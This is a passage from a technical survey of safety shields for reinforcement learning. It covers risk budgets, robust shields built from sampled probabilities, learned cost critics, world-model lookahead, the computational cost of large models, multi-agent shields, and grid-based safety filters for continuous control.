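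The comparison favours the shield because it had the exact safety dynamics, whereas CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to learn the dangers by trial and error. The results show how valuable it is to know the dynamics, but not which method would do better without that knowledge. The experiments also omit linear programming, although its poor scaling was the main motivation for the new method.

Pac-Man does show one reason the shield can scale better. The maze starts with a coin in every free position, and a full model must record which coins are left. With 100 coins, this multiplies the number of states by 2^100, or about 10^30. The coins do not affect whether the ghost catches Pac-Man, so interval iteration could ignore them and run on a model with just over 100,000 states, while PPO learned where to collect the coins.

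### What the budget costs

Adding the budget makes the state continuous, because q can take any value between U(s) and 1. As in Sauté RL, the agent has to learn how to act at every budget level. The allowances also enlarge the action space. An action with 1,000 possible outcomes may require 1,000 allowances, each of which affects how much risk remains for the others. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that these larger spaces may make learning slower than with other safe reinforcement learning algorithms.

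Like other shields, this one is only as reliable as its model. If the two-route robot's true crash probabilities are both twice the model's values, the 4/9 mix has a risk of 0.1 instead of 0.05, and the shield does not detect the error. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore allows for uncertainty in probabilities estimated from samples, and *ProSh* (2025) adapts the risk budget to agents that have no model.

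## Building a shield when the transition probabilities are unknown

A risk-budget shield guarantees safety only if engineers know how likely each dangerous outcome is, which they rarely do. Researchers have tried three substitutes for this knowledge. A set of plausible models estimated from samples preserves the guarantee with a chosen level of confidence. A learned estimate of future cost makes the guarantee depend on an error that is hard to measure. A neural network that simulates the future has so far reduced accidents without ruling them out. All three need data, which can be dangerous to collect.

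### Shielding against every plausible model

The method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) starts by trying each action many times in each state and counting where it leads. For each transition, these counts give a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. Each interval has at most a τ chance of missing the true probability, where the engineer chooses τ. If the model has ψ transitions, the probability that all the intervals are correct is at least 1 − ψτ.

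The shield then uses the budget rule from the previous section with the worst plausible probabilities:

Σ_a π(a) · max_P Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · q(s') ≤ q

The maximum is over all sets of probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. Value iteration with the same worst case gives the upper bound on the minimal risk. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy under the shield stays within the risk limit in the real environment, from the first episode of training. With 95 per cent confidence, there is a 5 per cent chance that the samples were misleading, in which case the whole shield may be unsafe.

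The two-route robot illustrates the drawback of this caution. In the table, the risk limit is 0.05, each route is assumed to produce its expected number of crashes, and a total error of 5 per cent is split between the two routes.

| Trips sampled per route | Highest plausible risk, long route | Highest plausible risk, short route | Permitted share of short trips | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
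| 100 | 0.062 | 0.188 | No shield possible | – |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.123 | 29% | 7.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.107 | 40% | 7.59 |
| Probabilities known | 0.010 | 0.100 | 44% | 7.78 |

After 100 trips, even the long route is too dangerous in some plausible models, so no policy meets the limit in all of them. The long route is in fact safe enough, but it takes more than 100 trips to establish that.

A shield built on point estimates treats the observed frequencies as exact, so it is available after 100 trips. However, 100 trips on the short route produce six or fewer crashes about 12 per cent of the time. If there are six crashes on the short route and one on the long route, this shield allows the short route on 80 per cent of trips, and the true risk is 0.082.

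Sampling alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, because a transition that has not occurred in 20,000 tries may occur in the next. The engineer must therefore either know which states can follow each action, as Shi and colleagues assumed, or assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. Sampling can miss a dangerous transition rarer than p_min, which would invalidate the guarantee.

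### How the number of samples grows

A simple formula, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how many samples are enough to estimate one probability to within ε, with a chance of error of at most τ:

N ≥ ln(2/τ) / (2ε²)

Ten times the precision therefore takes a hundred times as many samples. The number of transitions matters much less because it enters only through the logarithm. The table compares a single transition with a grid of 225 cells, where each of five actions can lead to five cells. This makes 5,625 transitions, which share a total error of 5 per cent.

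| Precision ε | Samples for a single transition | Samples per state-action pair in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 617 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 61,620 |
| 0.001 | 1.84 million | 6.16 million |

The grid has 1,125 state-action pairs, so a precision of 0.01 takes about 69 million samples in total.

Clopper–Pearson intervals are narrower than this formula suggests when a probability is close to 0 or 1. If an accident never happens in N tries, its highest plausible probability is about ln(2/τ)/N. With τ = 0.05, about 3,700 tries without an accident are enough to rule out a risk above 0.001, compared with 1.84 million under the general formula. Showing that a safe action is safe therefore takes far fewer tries than measuring a moderate risk to the same precision.

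### Tests of robust shields

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares four shields. One uses the exact transition probabilities and another uses point estimates. The other two are robust shields, one of which knows the possible transitions while the other knows only p_min. The tests used two versions each of media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair and an overall confidence of 95 per cent.

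The robust shields met the safety requirement whenever they could be built. The point-estimate shield often earned more reward but frequently broke the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. In a version of Pac-Man with slippery movement, small samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the requirement. With more samples, the robust shields became less restrictive and their rewards approached those of the shield with exact probabilities.

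The evidence is weaker for strict safety limits. Four of the six tasks allowed a risk of 0.5. The strictest limit was 0.01, for a rule requiring an agent that steps on a bomb to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, so a policy with a risk of 0.02, twice that limit, would complete an evaluation without a violation about 74 per cent of the time. For strict limits, confidence in the shield therefore has to come mainly from the proof.

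The proof of near-optimal reward is less useful in practice. It shows that the loss of reward approaches zero as samples accumulate, but its general bound includes a term that can grow exponentially with the number of states.

### A learned cost critic instead of a model

*ProSh*, from October 2025, trains a critic instead of estimating transition probabilities. The critic is a neural network that estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. The budget in *ProSh* limits the expected discounted cost, so single runs may exceed it.

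The agent proposes a distribution over actions and an allowance for each action. The shield raises any allowance that is below the critic's estimate of that action's cost. If the average allowance then exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose the budget is 5, the agent proposes an action with an allowance of 7, and the lowest estimated cost of any action is 3. Ignoring discounting, the shield takes each of these two actions with probability 0.5, which lowers the average allowance to 5.

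The guarantee is

expected cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where x₀ is the initial budget and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 200 times Δ. An error of 0.01 permits an excess of 2, and an error of 0.05 permits an excess of 10, which would double a limit of 10. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a total cost above 100, so the bound is meaningless once Δ reaches 0.5. An untrained critic can easily be that far off. The bound holds throughout training, but it offers little protection at the start, when the agent knows least.

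The error shrinks under certain conditions. In a finite model, for example, Q-learning converges to the correct costs if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but a cautious agent avoids some of those actions.

ProSh has been proven to keep the best policy available only in deterministic environments. When an action has several possible outcomes, ProSh gives each next state the same margin above its estimated minimum cost. The delivery robot would therefore have to split its risk equally between ordinary and urgent orders and would earn 10.00, whereas it could earn 12.22 by saving the risk for urgent orders. The robust shield's theory allows unequal margins, but its implementation also uses equal ones to simplify the agent's choice.

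The tests covered six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots with cost limits, and used three training runs for each. The competing methods included CPO, the related method FOCOPS, two Lagrangian methods, and PPO-Saute, which combines PPO with the budget-tracking method of Sootla and colleagues.

| Task | Cost limit | ProSh's cost during training | ProSh's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
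| Half Cheetah, running | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Higher than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
| Hopper, hopping | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Lower than PPO-Saute, which was also safe |
| Point robot, circling | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps | Higher than PPO-Saute |
| Car, circling | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps | Slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 5 | Below the limit on average, but not reliably | Lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
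| Car, reaching goals | 5 | Below the limit on average, but not reliably | Slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |

In the last two tasks, PPO-Saute was the only method that stayed safe, but it earned almost no reward. ProSh balanced safety and reward better on these tasks, but had occasional small violations.

### Simulating the future before each action

A third approach looks ahead from the current state. An early version for Atari games, bounded prescience shielding, used the game's own simulator. In the worst case it had to check every sequence of actions, so it looked only five steps ahead. With 18 joystick actions, five steps already give 1.9 million sequences. Latent shielding replaces the simulator with a world model, a neural network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change. These predictions take little enough computation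 that the shield can look 15 steps ahead.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended this method. The agent needs no model in advance, but after every step it must receive a label that tells it whether the current state is unsafe. It learns a world model, a task policy that pursues reward, and a backup policy that minimises cost. Before each action, the shield does the following:

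1. It simulates 512 futures in the world model. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the task policy for 15 steps.
2. It uses a learned safety critic to estimate the danger beyond the last simulated step, which extends the horizon to 30 steps.
3. It accepts the action if at least 99 per cent of the futures are safe, which means that at most five may be unsafe. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

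The 99 per cent threshold comes from subtracting a 0.09 allowance for estimation error from the permitted risk of 0.1, which leaves a risk of 0.01. This shield predicts what the agent itself would do after the current action, so it can intervene against a reckless agent while there is still time to brake. A δ-shield instead assumes the safest possible behaviour after that action.

Each decision requires simulating 512 futures of 15 steps, which takes 7,680 steps of the world model, or about 7.7 billion for a million decisions. The futures are independent, so a graphics processor can simulate them in parallel, and each decision then takes only 15 steps in sequence.

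The statistical guarantee is hard to meet with these settings. For an error of 0.09 and 99 per cent confidence, 328 futures would be enough with a perfect world model, but the theorem requires 1,309 with a learned one. The learned model must also be very accurate, because errors accumulate over the simulated steps. To keep the total error within 0.09 over 30 steps, the predicted probabilities can be off by at most 0.003 per step. For a grid with four actions and four possible next cells, the formula in the 2023 paper then requires about 14 million visits to each relevant state-action pair.

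Even a correct estimate covers only one check, so the shield can permit a risk of up to 0.1 each time, and these risks can add up, as they can with a δ-shield. If the shield rejects an action, safety depends on how well the backup policy has learned its task.

### Results on Safety Gym and Atari

In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) applied the method to Safety Gym with camera images as input. At first, the shield and the task policy worked against each other. The task policy steered through a hazard, the shield braked, and the task policy steered back towards it. Training the task policy with a penalty for predicted costs reduced this conflict.

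The table compares the version with the simplest penalty against a Lagrangian method that used the same type of world model. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Task | Training frames | Violations with shield | Violations, Lagrangian | Return with shield | Return, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
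| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield reduced violations by 43 to 63 per cent, but thousands remained. The shielded agents also earned less reward, partly because they learned more slowly. After 10 million frames on PointGoal1, a version with a more elaborate penalty nearly matched the Lagrangian method's return (19.5 against 19.7) and had 17,049 violations, compared with 46,153 for the Lagrangian method. The version with the simplest penalty became unstable during this longer run.

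The earlier Atari experiments had only one training run per game, and the effect of shielding varied widely. In Kung-Fu Master, violations fell from 427,476 without a shield to 10,936 with one. In Enduro, a racing game, they fell only from 167,933 to 132,147, and Rainbow, a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism, had even fewer, at 108,000. In all five games, the shielded agent's best score was about as high as the unshielded agent's or higher. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that this is because safety and reward largely coincide in these games, which is not true of every task.

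### Can the data be gathered safely?

An agent needs data to build a shield, and gathering that data may be unsafe without one. In the robust shielding tests, the bomb grid had 225 cells and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples per state-action pair requires 22.5 million moves. Moves succeed with probability 0.9, so sampling a single move onto a bomb 20,000 times causes about 18,000 explosions.

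The simplest approach is to use a simulator, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes either a simulator or existing data. The simulator only needs to reproduce the safety dynamics. However, the confidence level then applies to the simulator rather than the real system. If a crash is twice as likely in reality as in the simulator, more simulated samples make engineers more confident in the estimate without correcting the error.

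Another option is to collect data with a policy already known to be safe. A robust shield does not need data on every action. An untried action has an interval from 0 to 1 for each possible outcome, so the shield assumes the worst outcome and usually blocks the action. This reduces reward but not safety. Data on one acceptable action in each state the agent may reach can be enough for a first shield, and the logs of an existing controller may provide it.

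The learned methods lack such a starting point. ProSh gathers data partly by switching to its backup policy during an episode, but that policy also starts untrained. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their method offers few guarantees early in training and suggest starting from offline or expert data. Engineers can also write a backup policy by hand when the safe response is obvious, such as braking a car.

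A third approach is to start with a deliberately pessimistic model, one that includes every possible outcome. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) assume that engineers provide such a model and a safe fallback controller. The agent uses a separate, learned model only to choose among safe actions, so errors in the learned model can cause detours but not accidents. The experiments used grid worlds, where listing all possible outcomes is easy.

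Engineers can also make the shield adaptive by relaxing a pessimistic model as data come in. Suppose they can guarantee only that the two-route robot's long route has a risk of at most 0.04, and must assume that the short route always ends in a crash. The robot may then take the short route on about 1 per cent of trips. Collecting 1,000 short trips takes about 96,000 trips, with around 1,050 crashes. Sampling each route 1,000 times directly would cause only about 110 crashes, but half of those trips would have twice the permitted risk. The cautious method keeps every trip within the limit but causes more crashes before the data are complete, though the robot also makes useful deliveries during that time.

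The permitted error probability must also be divided among the shield's updates. If ten updates equally share a total of 5 per cent, each set of intervals may fail with a probability of at most 0.5 per cent. By Hoeffding's formula, keeping the interval for a single transition at the same width then takes about 60 per cent more samples.

Other methods learn a shield from accidents instead. Goodall and Belardinelli cite a 2022 method by Shperberg, Liu and Stone, subtitled "Never Repeat the Same Mistake", that does this online. Blocking an action only after it first goes wrong may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck under a sofa, but not when the first mistake may be fatal, as with the button that either earns a reward or causes an explosion.

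## Why shields become expensive as the model grows

A model can be too large for engineers to compute a shield, even if they know every transition probability. Shielding requires computation to build the model, solve it, and check the agent's actions at every step. Checking is usually fast because the shield only looks up stored results, and Heck and colleagues' shields processed hundreds or thousands of queries per second. Building and solving the model usually take far more computation.

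To use Pranger and Könighofer's software, an engineer has to describe the environment in PRISM's modelling language and write a function that translates the agent's observations into model states. The software computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts, and stores the results. The description may fit on a page, but the number of states it defines grows exponentially with the number of variables, which computer scientists call state-space explosion.

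### How the states multiply

Suppose an agent and its pursuers move around a maze of 285 cells. If we ignore walls and the direction each one faces, every combination of positions is a state, so each additional pursuer multiplies the number of states by 285.

| Pursuers | Joint positions | Memory for one 8-byte number per state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81,225 | 0.65 megabytes |
| 2 | 23 million | 185 megabytes |
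| 3 | 6.6 billion | 53 gigabytes |
| 4 | 1.9 trillion | 15 terabytes |

In Jansen and colleagues' model of Pac-Man, the players move one after another, so each state also records whose turn it is. With four pursuers, this multiplies the number of states by five, to 9.4 trillion.

The safety rule can add states too, because the algorithm combines the model with the rule's automaton. In the worst case, the number of combined states is the product of the two state counts. A rule such as "never share a cell with a pursuer" adds almost nothing, because the positions already show whether the agent has broken it. A rule that an agent must not be in a doorway exactly ten steps after opening a gate adds far more. The automaton must record in which of the last ten steps the agent opened a gate, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 states. With one pursuer, the 81,225 joint positions become 83 million states. A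 delay of 20 steps would multiply the joint positions by about a million.

According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), the time needed to check a formula in PRISM's logic is polynomial in the size of the model but doubly exponential in the length of the formula. In the worst case, it can grow like 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n.

### Linear programming compared with value iteration

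Computing a classical shield takes only a backward search, which runs in time proportional to the size of the model. A shield that allows some risk also requires computing the minimal risk V_min, by linear programming, value iteration or policy iteration. Policy iteration alternates between calculating a policy's exact value and switching to better actions wherever that value shows they exist.

Linear programming has a better worst-case guarantee than value iteration because it always takes polynomial time. In Haddad and Monmege's row of cells, the number of sweeps value iteration needs roughly doubles each time the row gains a cell at both ends.

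Discounting would limit this growth. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013, first appeared in 1995) reports that value iteration takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. The number of sweeps can still grow in proportion to log(1/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ), which is about 460 for γ = 0.99 and 6,900 for γ = 0.999. V_min has no discount, so this bound does not apply to it. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) reports that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations in policy iteration depends only on the numbers of states and actions, while in value iteration it can also depend on the sizes of the rewards and probabilities.

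Value iteration is popular because each sweep takes little computation. In the maze with one pursuer, suppose the agent has four moves and the pursuer has four possible replies. One sweep then takes 81,225 · 16, or about 1.3 million, multiplications. At a billion operations per second, 10,000 sweeps take about 13 seconds. The linear program for the same maze has one constraint for each of 324,900 state-action pairs. Exact policy iteration must solve a system of 81,225 equations in every round. Plain Gaussian elimination would take about 81,225³ operations, or about six days at the same speed, though methods that exploit the system's many zeros can be much faster.

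*On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* calls the linear programming algorithms that provably run in polynomial time impractical for most MDPs, and the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that nobody had shown them to be efficient in practice. Linear programming software has improved greatly since then, but value iteration remains the usual choice. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* attributes this to its scalability and performance, and *Sound Value Iteration* reports that PRISM and Storm, another leading model checker, use it by default.

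*Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports measurements on problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition. Its exact policy iteration was practical only for small problems, because the work of Gaussian elimination grows with the cube of the number of states. PRISM was much faster because it only approximates the value of each policy. Storm gave exact results and solved more of the problems. Exact arithmetic also slowed one form of value iteration, because the fractions representing the values grew longer with every update.

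These measurements explain why exact policy iteration is rare, but they do not show how much faster value iteration is than linear programming. A default setting reflects the developers' judgement about typical models, but linear programming could well be faster on a model like the row of cells.

The choice of algorithm matters less if the shield considers only the next h steps. Könighofer and colleagues note that the computation then takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and h. Looking ten steps ahead takes exactly ten sweeps, so there is no need to test for convergence. But a large number of states still makes each sweep slow. With four pursuers in the maze, a single sweep takes about 1.9 × 10^15 multiplications, or 22 days at a billion per second.

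### Hidden states and several agents

The shields so far have relied on knowing the exact state. A robot with limited sensors may be unable to determine where it is or what lies behind a wall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that tracks the set of states the agent could be in. For example, a robot that is in cell 3 or 4 and moves right must then be in cell 4 or 5. If only cell 5 has a lamp and the robot detects no lamp, it must be in cell 4. The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe whatever it observes next.

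A model with n states has up to 2^n − 1 such sets, which is about a million for 20 states and about 6 × 10^85 for 285. Carr and colleagues report that finding a policy that certainly avoids the bad states and reaches its goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time on some models. They also report that finding the policy with the highest reward is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case.

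Carr and colleagues avoid listing every set of possible states by using a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Their method needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. This makes the shield cautious, because it treats a very unlikely state in the set like any other. In tests on six small simulated tasks, agents without a shield still made unsafe choices even when they received the set of possible states as an extra input.

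Shielding several agents requires even more computation, even when they can see everything. If each agent has five actions, ten agents have 5^10, or about 9.8 million, joint actions in every state. If the agents cannot share what they see, each must choose without knowing what the others will do. Könighofer and colleagues note that most verification problems are undecidable in such distributed settings.

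### Leaving out what does not affect safety

The most effective way to shrink a model is often to drop variables that matter only for reward, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did with the coins in their version of Pac-Man. Leaving out the dots in classic Pac-Man reduces Jansen and colleagues' model from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. This factor of 10^38 corresponds to about 126 dots, each either eaten or not.

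The smaller model is no longer enough to compute the best policy, so the agent has to learn from experience where to collect rewards. An engineer also has to judge correctly which variables are irrelevant. In the original arcade game, four large dots each make the ghosts harmless for a few seconds. An accurate safety model has to record which of the four dots are left and how many steps of the effect remain. If the effect lasts 40 steps, this multiplies the number of states by 16 · 41 = 656. The engineer could instead assume that the ghosts are always dangerous, which would keep the shield safe but stop Pac-Man from chasing harmless ghosts. Leaving out a real danger, like the ice in the earlier heat example, would invalidate the guarantee.

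### Looking ahead a few steps while the agent runs

A shield can also ignore states that the agent cannot reach soon. In an open warehouse of 100 by 100 cells, a robot can reach at most 221 cells within ten steps. For two robots with known positions, the next ten steps involve at most 221², or 48,841, pairs of positions instead of 100 million. A second robot more than 20 cells away cannot meet the first within ten steps, so the model can leave it out. However, with four other robots nearby, there may still be as many as 221^5, or about 530 billion, combinations.

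Online shielding performs this calculation while the agent is acting. Suppose a robot makes decisions only at crossings. While it drives down a corridor, the shield builds a small model of everything that could happen up to a fixed number of steps after the next crossing. It computes the risk of each possible turn there and blocks those that are too risky. If another robot makes a decision in the meantime, the shield can update its estimates. The shield doesn't need to store a table of all states, and the map can change during operation. Heck and colleagues' online construction is a different method, which builds a shield from recorded choices.

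In a two-player version of the computer game Snake, computing the shield up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. With 20 steps it took under a second on average but about three seconds in the worst case, and with nearly 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. Longer snakes hardly increased the time, although they multiply the number of states in the full game. A simple agent trained with a 15-step shield never lost through a collision during training. After training, it won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without a shield.

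The main drawback is that the computing time has no fixed limit. If the shield has not finished when the robot reaches the crossing, the robot must be able to wait, which a forklift can do but an aircraft cannot. The shield also cannot detect a trap beyond its horizon, and extending the horizon increases the computing time exponentially.

Switching the shield off after training saves this computing time but removes the safety guarantee. In the Snake experiments, neural network agents trained with a shield usually collided more often without it than agents that had never had one. Carr and colleagues report a better result for agents whose shield they phased out gradually.

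Jansen and colleagues save further time by considering one ghost at a time. With four ghosts in the 285-cell maze, this replaces one model of 1.9 trillion joint positions with four of 81,225. They treat the dangers from different ghosts as independent, so risks of 0.1 and 0.2 combine to 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.28. But each risk assumes the best response to that ghost alone, and Pac-Man can follow only one plan. If a ghost approaches from each end of a corridor, Pac-Man could escape the left ghost by running right and the right ghost by running left. Both risks are therefore 0, and so is the combined estimate, even though capture is certain. Jansen and colleagues attribute Pac-Man's defeats in the larger mazes to the ten-step horizon, but treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed.

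### One shield for each agent

If engineers control all the agents in a model, each agent can have its own shield. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) test this on a line of cars. The environment controls the first car. Each of the other cars must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car in front. It observes only that distance and the speeds of the two cars, and once a second it chooses to brake, accelerate or keep its speed.

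If we count distances in whole metres and speeds in steps of 2 m/s from −10 to 20, a shield for one car has to cover about 51,000 safe combinations. A central shield for three cars has to cover 162 million, and one for ten cars about 5 × 10^32.

A shield based only on its own car's observations cannot guarantee safety, because a car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it, and after a crash it is stuck and can no longer keep its distance from the car in front. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by designing each shield under the assumption that the car behind will not hit its car, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The last car in the line has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption, and the guarantees for the other cars build on it in turn.

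Separate shields take far less time to compute than a central one. After 12 hours, Brorholt and colleagues had completed less than 3 per cent of the computation of a central shield for three cars. When they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes and separate shields took three seconds. For the full distance, they computed one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. They observed no violations when they evaluated the trained cars.

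This approach needs suitable guarantees, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art". The guarantees also must not depend on each other in a circle. For example, two cars at a crossroads that each assume the other will give way may both drive on and collide. One car has to guarantee that it will give way before the other can rely on this. Separate shields can also block joint actions that a central shield would allow, because the central one can coordinate the cars.

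Agents that see little and cannot communicate need more than a fixed order. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, let an engineer specify acceptable sequences of joint states. Their software turns this specification into a global shield, then a local shield for each agent. The local shield tracks which states the global shield could be in, given what the agent has seen. Even agents that see nothing can then avoid each other by following an agreed schedule.

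The number of shield states can grow very fast, because each state of the global shield contains a set of possible environment states, and each state of a local shield is a set of global shield states. With four environment states and a one-step description, the global shield can have 2^4 + 2 = 18 states, and a local shield can have 2^18 = 262,144. Many of these states may be unreachable in practice.

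Yang and Yoshida tested a strict and a permissive shield on random grids. The table shows results for 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles, where each agent chooses at random among its permitted actions. A shield fails when it cannot offer an agent any set of actions guaranteed to be safe.

| Agents | Range of view | All reach their targets, strict shield | All reach their targets, permissive shield | Permissive shield fails |
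|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | None | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Neither shield allowed a collision, whereas without a shield two agents collided in 72.7 per cent of runs and three agents in 96.9 per cent. The strict shield never failed, but it often made the agents stay in place. These environments are tiny, since nine obstacles leave seven free cells and three agents can be arranged in only 210 ways.

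### Symbolic representations

A symbolic representation describes a set of states by a rule instead of listing them. The usual form is a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions that merges identical parts. Suppose two drones can each be in one of 2^20 (about a million) positions, each with a 20-digit binary code. The drones have about a trillion joint positions, but a diagram with 62 nodes can describe all collisions by comparing the two codes digit by digit.

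The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the questions. If the questions cover all the digits of the first drone's position before any of the second's, the diagram has to store the whole code and needs over three million nodes. Finding a good order can be difficult, and some sets have no small diagram in any order.

Symbolic representations suit a classical shield, which only has to separate safe states from dangerous ones. A shield that tolerates risk also needs the value of V_min in every state. If nearly every state has a different value, a decision diagram has little to merge and may be larger than a plain table. Pranger and Könighofer's software currently lists every state explicitly, which they say restricts shielding to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic model checking.

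### Models with billions of states

In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues state that current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, citing the 2020 conference paper by Jansen and colleagues. In Jansen and colleagues' experiments with classic Pac-Man, the full safety model has about a trillion states. They solved many separate models of roughly a million states, each covering one ghost and the next ten steps, rather than the full model.

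The largest maze took 269,426 runs of the model checker and about five and a half hours on one processor core. That averages 0.07 seconds per run, so many of the models were probably much smaller than a million states. The runs are independent, so several cores can share the work.

The claim therefore reasonably describes the environment's size, but the experiment does not show that anyone can compute V_min for a billion states over an unlimited horizon. Heck et al. and Hamel-De le Court et al. did use an unlimited horizon, but they tested models with at most a little over 100,000 states. With 16 transitions per state and 12 bytes per transition, a billion-state model would take up about 190 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a large server. Adding one more pursuer in the 285-cell maze would raise this to about 55 terabytes, even if the number of transitions per state stayed the same.

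## Safety filters for continuous control

A drone's position, speed and tilt are real numbers, so no shield can list every possible state. Engineers can divide each variable into intervals, but even a drone that flies only in a vertical plane has six variables: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt and one for rotation speed. Dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10^12 cells, and storing one 8-byte number per cell takes 8 terabytes. A full drone model with 13 variables would have 10^26 cells.

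Safety filters are the counterpart of shields in continuous control. They change an agent's proposed control input only as much as safety requires. Some look up a safe region computed in advance, some check an inequality, and some search for an escape route at every step. All need a model of how the system moves.

A car approaching a parked lorry illustrates the differences. Its state is the gap x to the lorry and the speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so at 20 m/s it must start braking fully at least 40 metres away.

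### Dividing the state space into cells

The most direct approach is to build a classical shield on a grid. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) divides the state space into equal squares, or hypercubes in higher dimensions. For each cell and action, the algorithm finds every cell the system might reach from any point in that cell. It then works backwards from the unsafe cells, as for any classical shield.

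The shield is safe because it assumes the worst point in each cell, but the rounding errors add up over time. Suppose the car acts once a second and the grid divides speed into steps of 5 m/s and the gap into steps of 10 metres. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 50 metres, one second of full braking leaves a gap of 32.5 metres. The shield rounds this down to 30, the near edge of the cell. It rounds down again after each further second and eventually predicts a crash, although the car would stop with 10 metres to spare.

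| Length of each cell | Gap the shield requires at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 80 m |
| 10 m | 60 m |
| 1 m | 42 m |
| Exact calculation | 40 m |

Smaller cells reduce the error but need more memory. With six variables, halving the cell width in every direction multiplies the number of cells by 64. Brorholt found that a coarse grid could leave no safe action even in the initial state, and concluded that the method is most useful for systems with few variables and fixed bounds. The method prevented all violations in two small test problems, a random walk with a deadline and a bouncing ball. Adding the shield only after training sometimes greatly reduced performance.

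A recent application stays within these limits. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) trains an agent to control a simulated aircraft. The state has four variables (altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass), divided into a grid of about 10,000 cells, and the agent chooses among five angles of attack and four throttle settings. The aircraft must stay between Mach 4 and Mach 15 and within limits on air pressure, heating and structural load. Before training, an algorithm removes every cell from which the aircraft cannot keep to these limits, and the agent then learns using only actions that lead to the remaining cells. In the reported run, the aircraft started with its flight-path angle outside the target range, returned to level cruise and broke no limit.

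Rastgoftar's guarantee is weaker than Brorholt's because the algorithm checks only one representative point per cell. In the car example with 20-metre cells, it would treat a car 21 metres from the lorry as if it were 30 metres away. The aircraft's grid averages only ten intervals per variable. If ten intervals covered altitudes from 20 to 60 km, each would span 4 km, over which air density changes by roughly 40 per cent. The proof therefore applies to the grid model but not to the continuous simulation, and the training procedure includes a reset in case the aircraft breaks a hard limit. Rastgoftar leaves model uncertainty to future work.

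### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the boundary of the safe region without rounding to the worst point of a cell. Like the classical shield, it treats control as a game against the environment, which may be wind or a hostile aircraft. Let g(s) be the distance from state s to the unsafe set, with negative values inside it. The value function is the smallest distance that occurs in the next τ seconds if both sides play as well as possible:

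V(τ, s) = sup_u inf_d min_{0 ≤ t ≤ τ} g(s(t))

The controller chooses inputs u to maximize this minimum under the worst-case disturbance d. If V is positive, the controller can avoid the unsafe set for τ seconds whatever the disturbance is.

For the car, g is the gap. Without disturbances, and with enough time to stop, the value is

V = x − v²/10.

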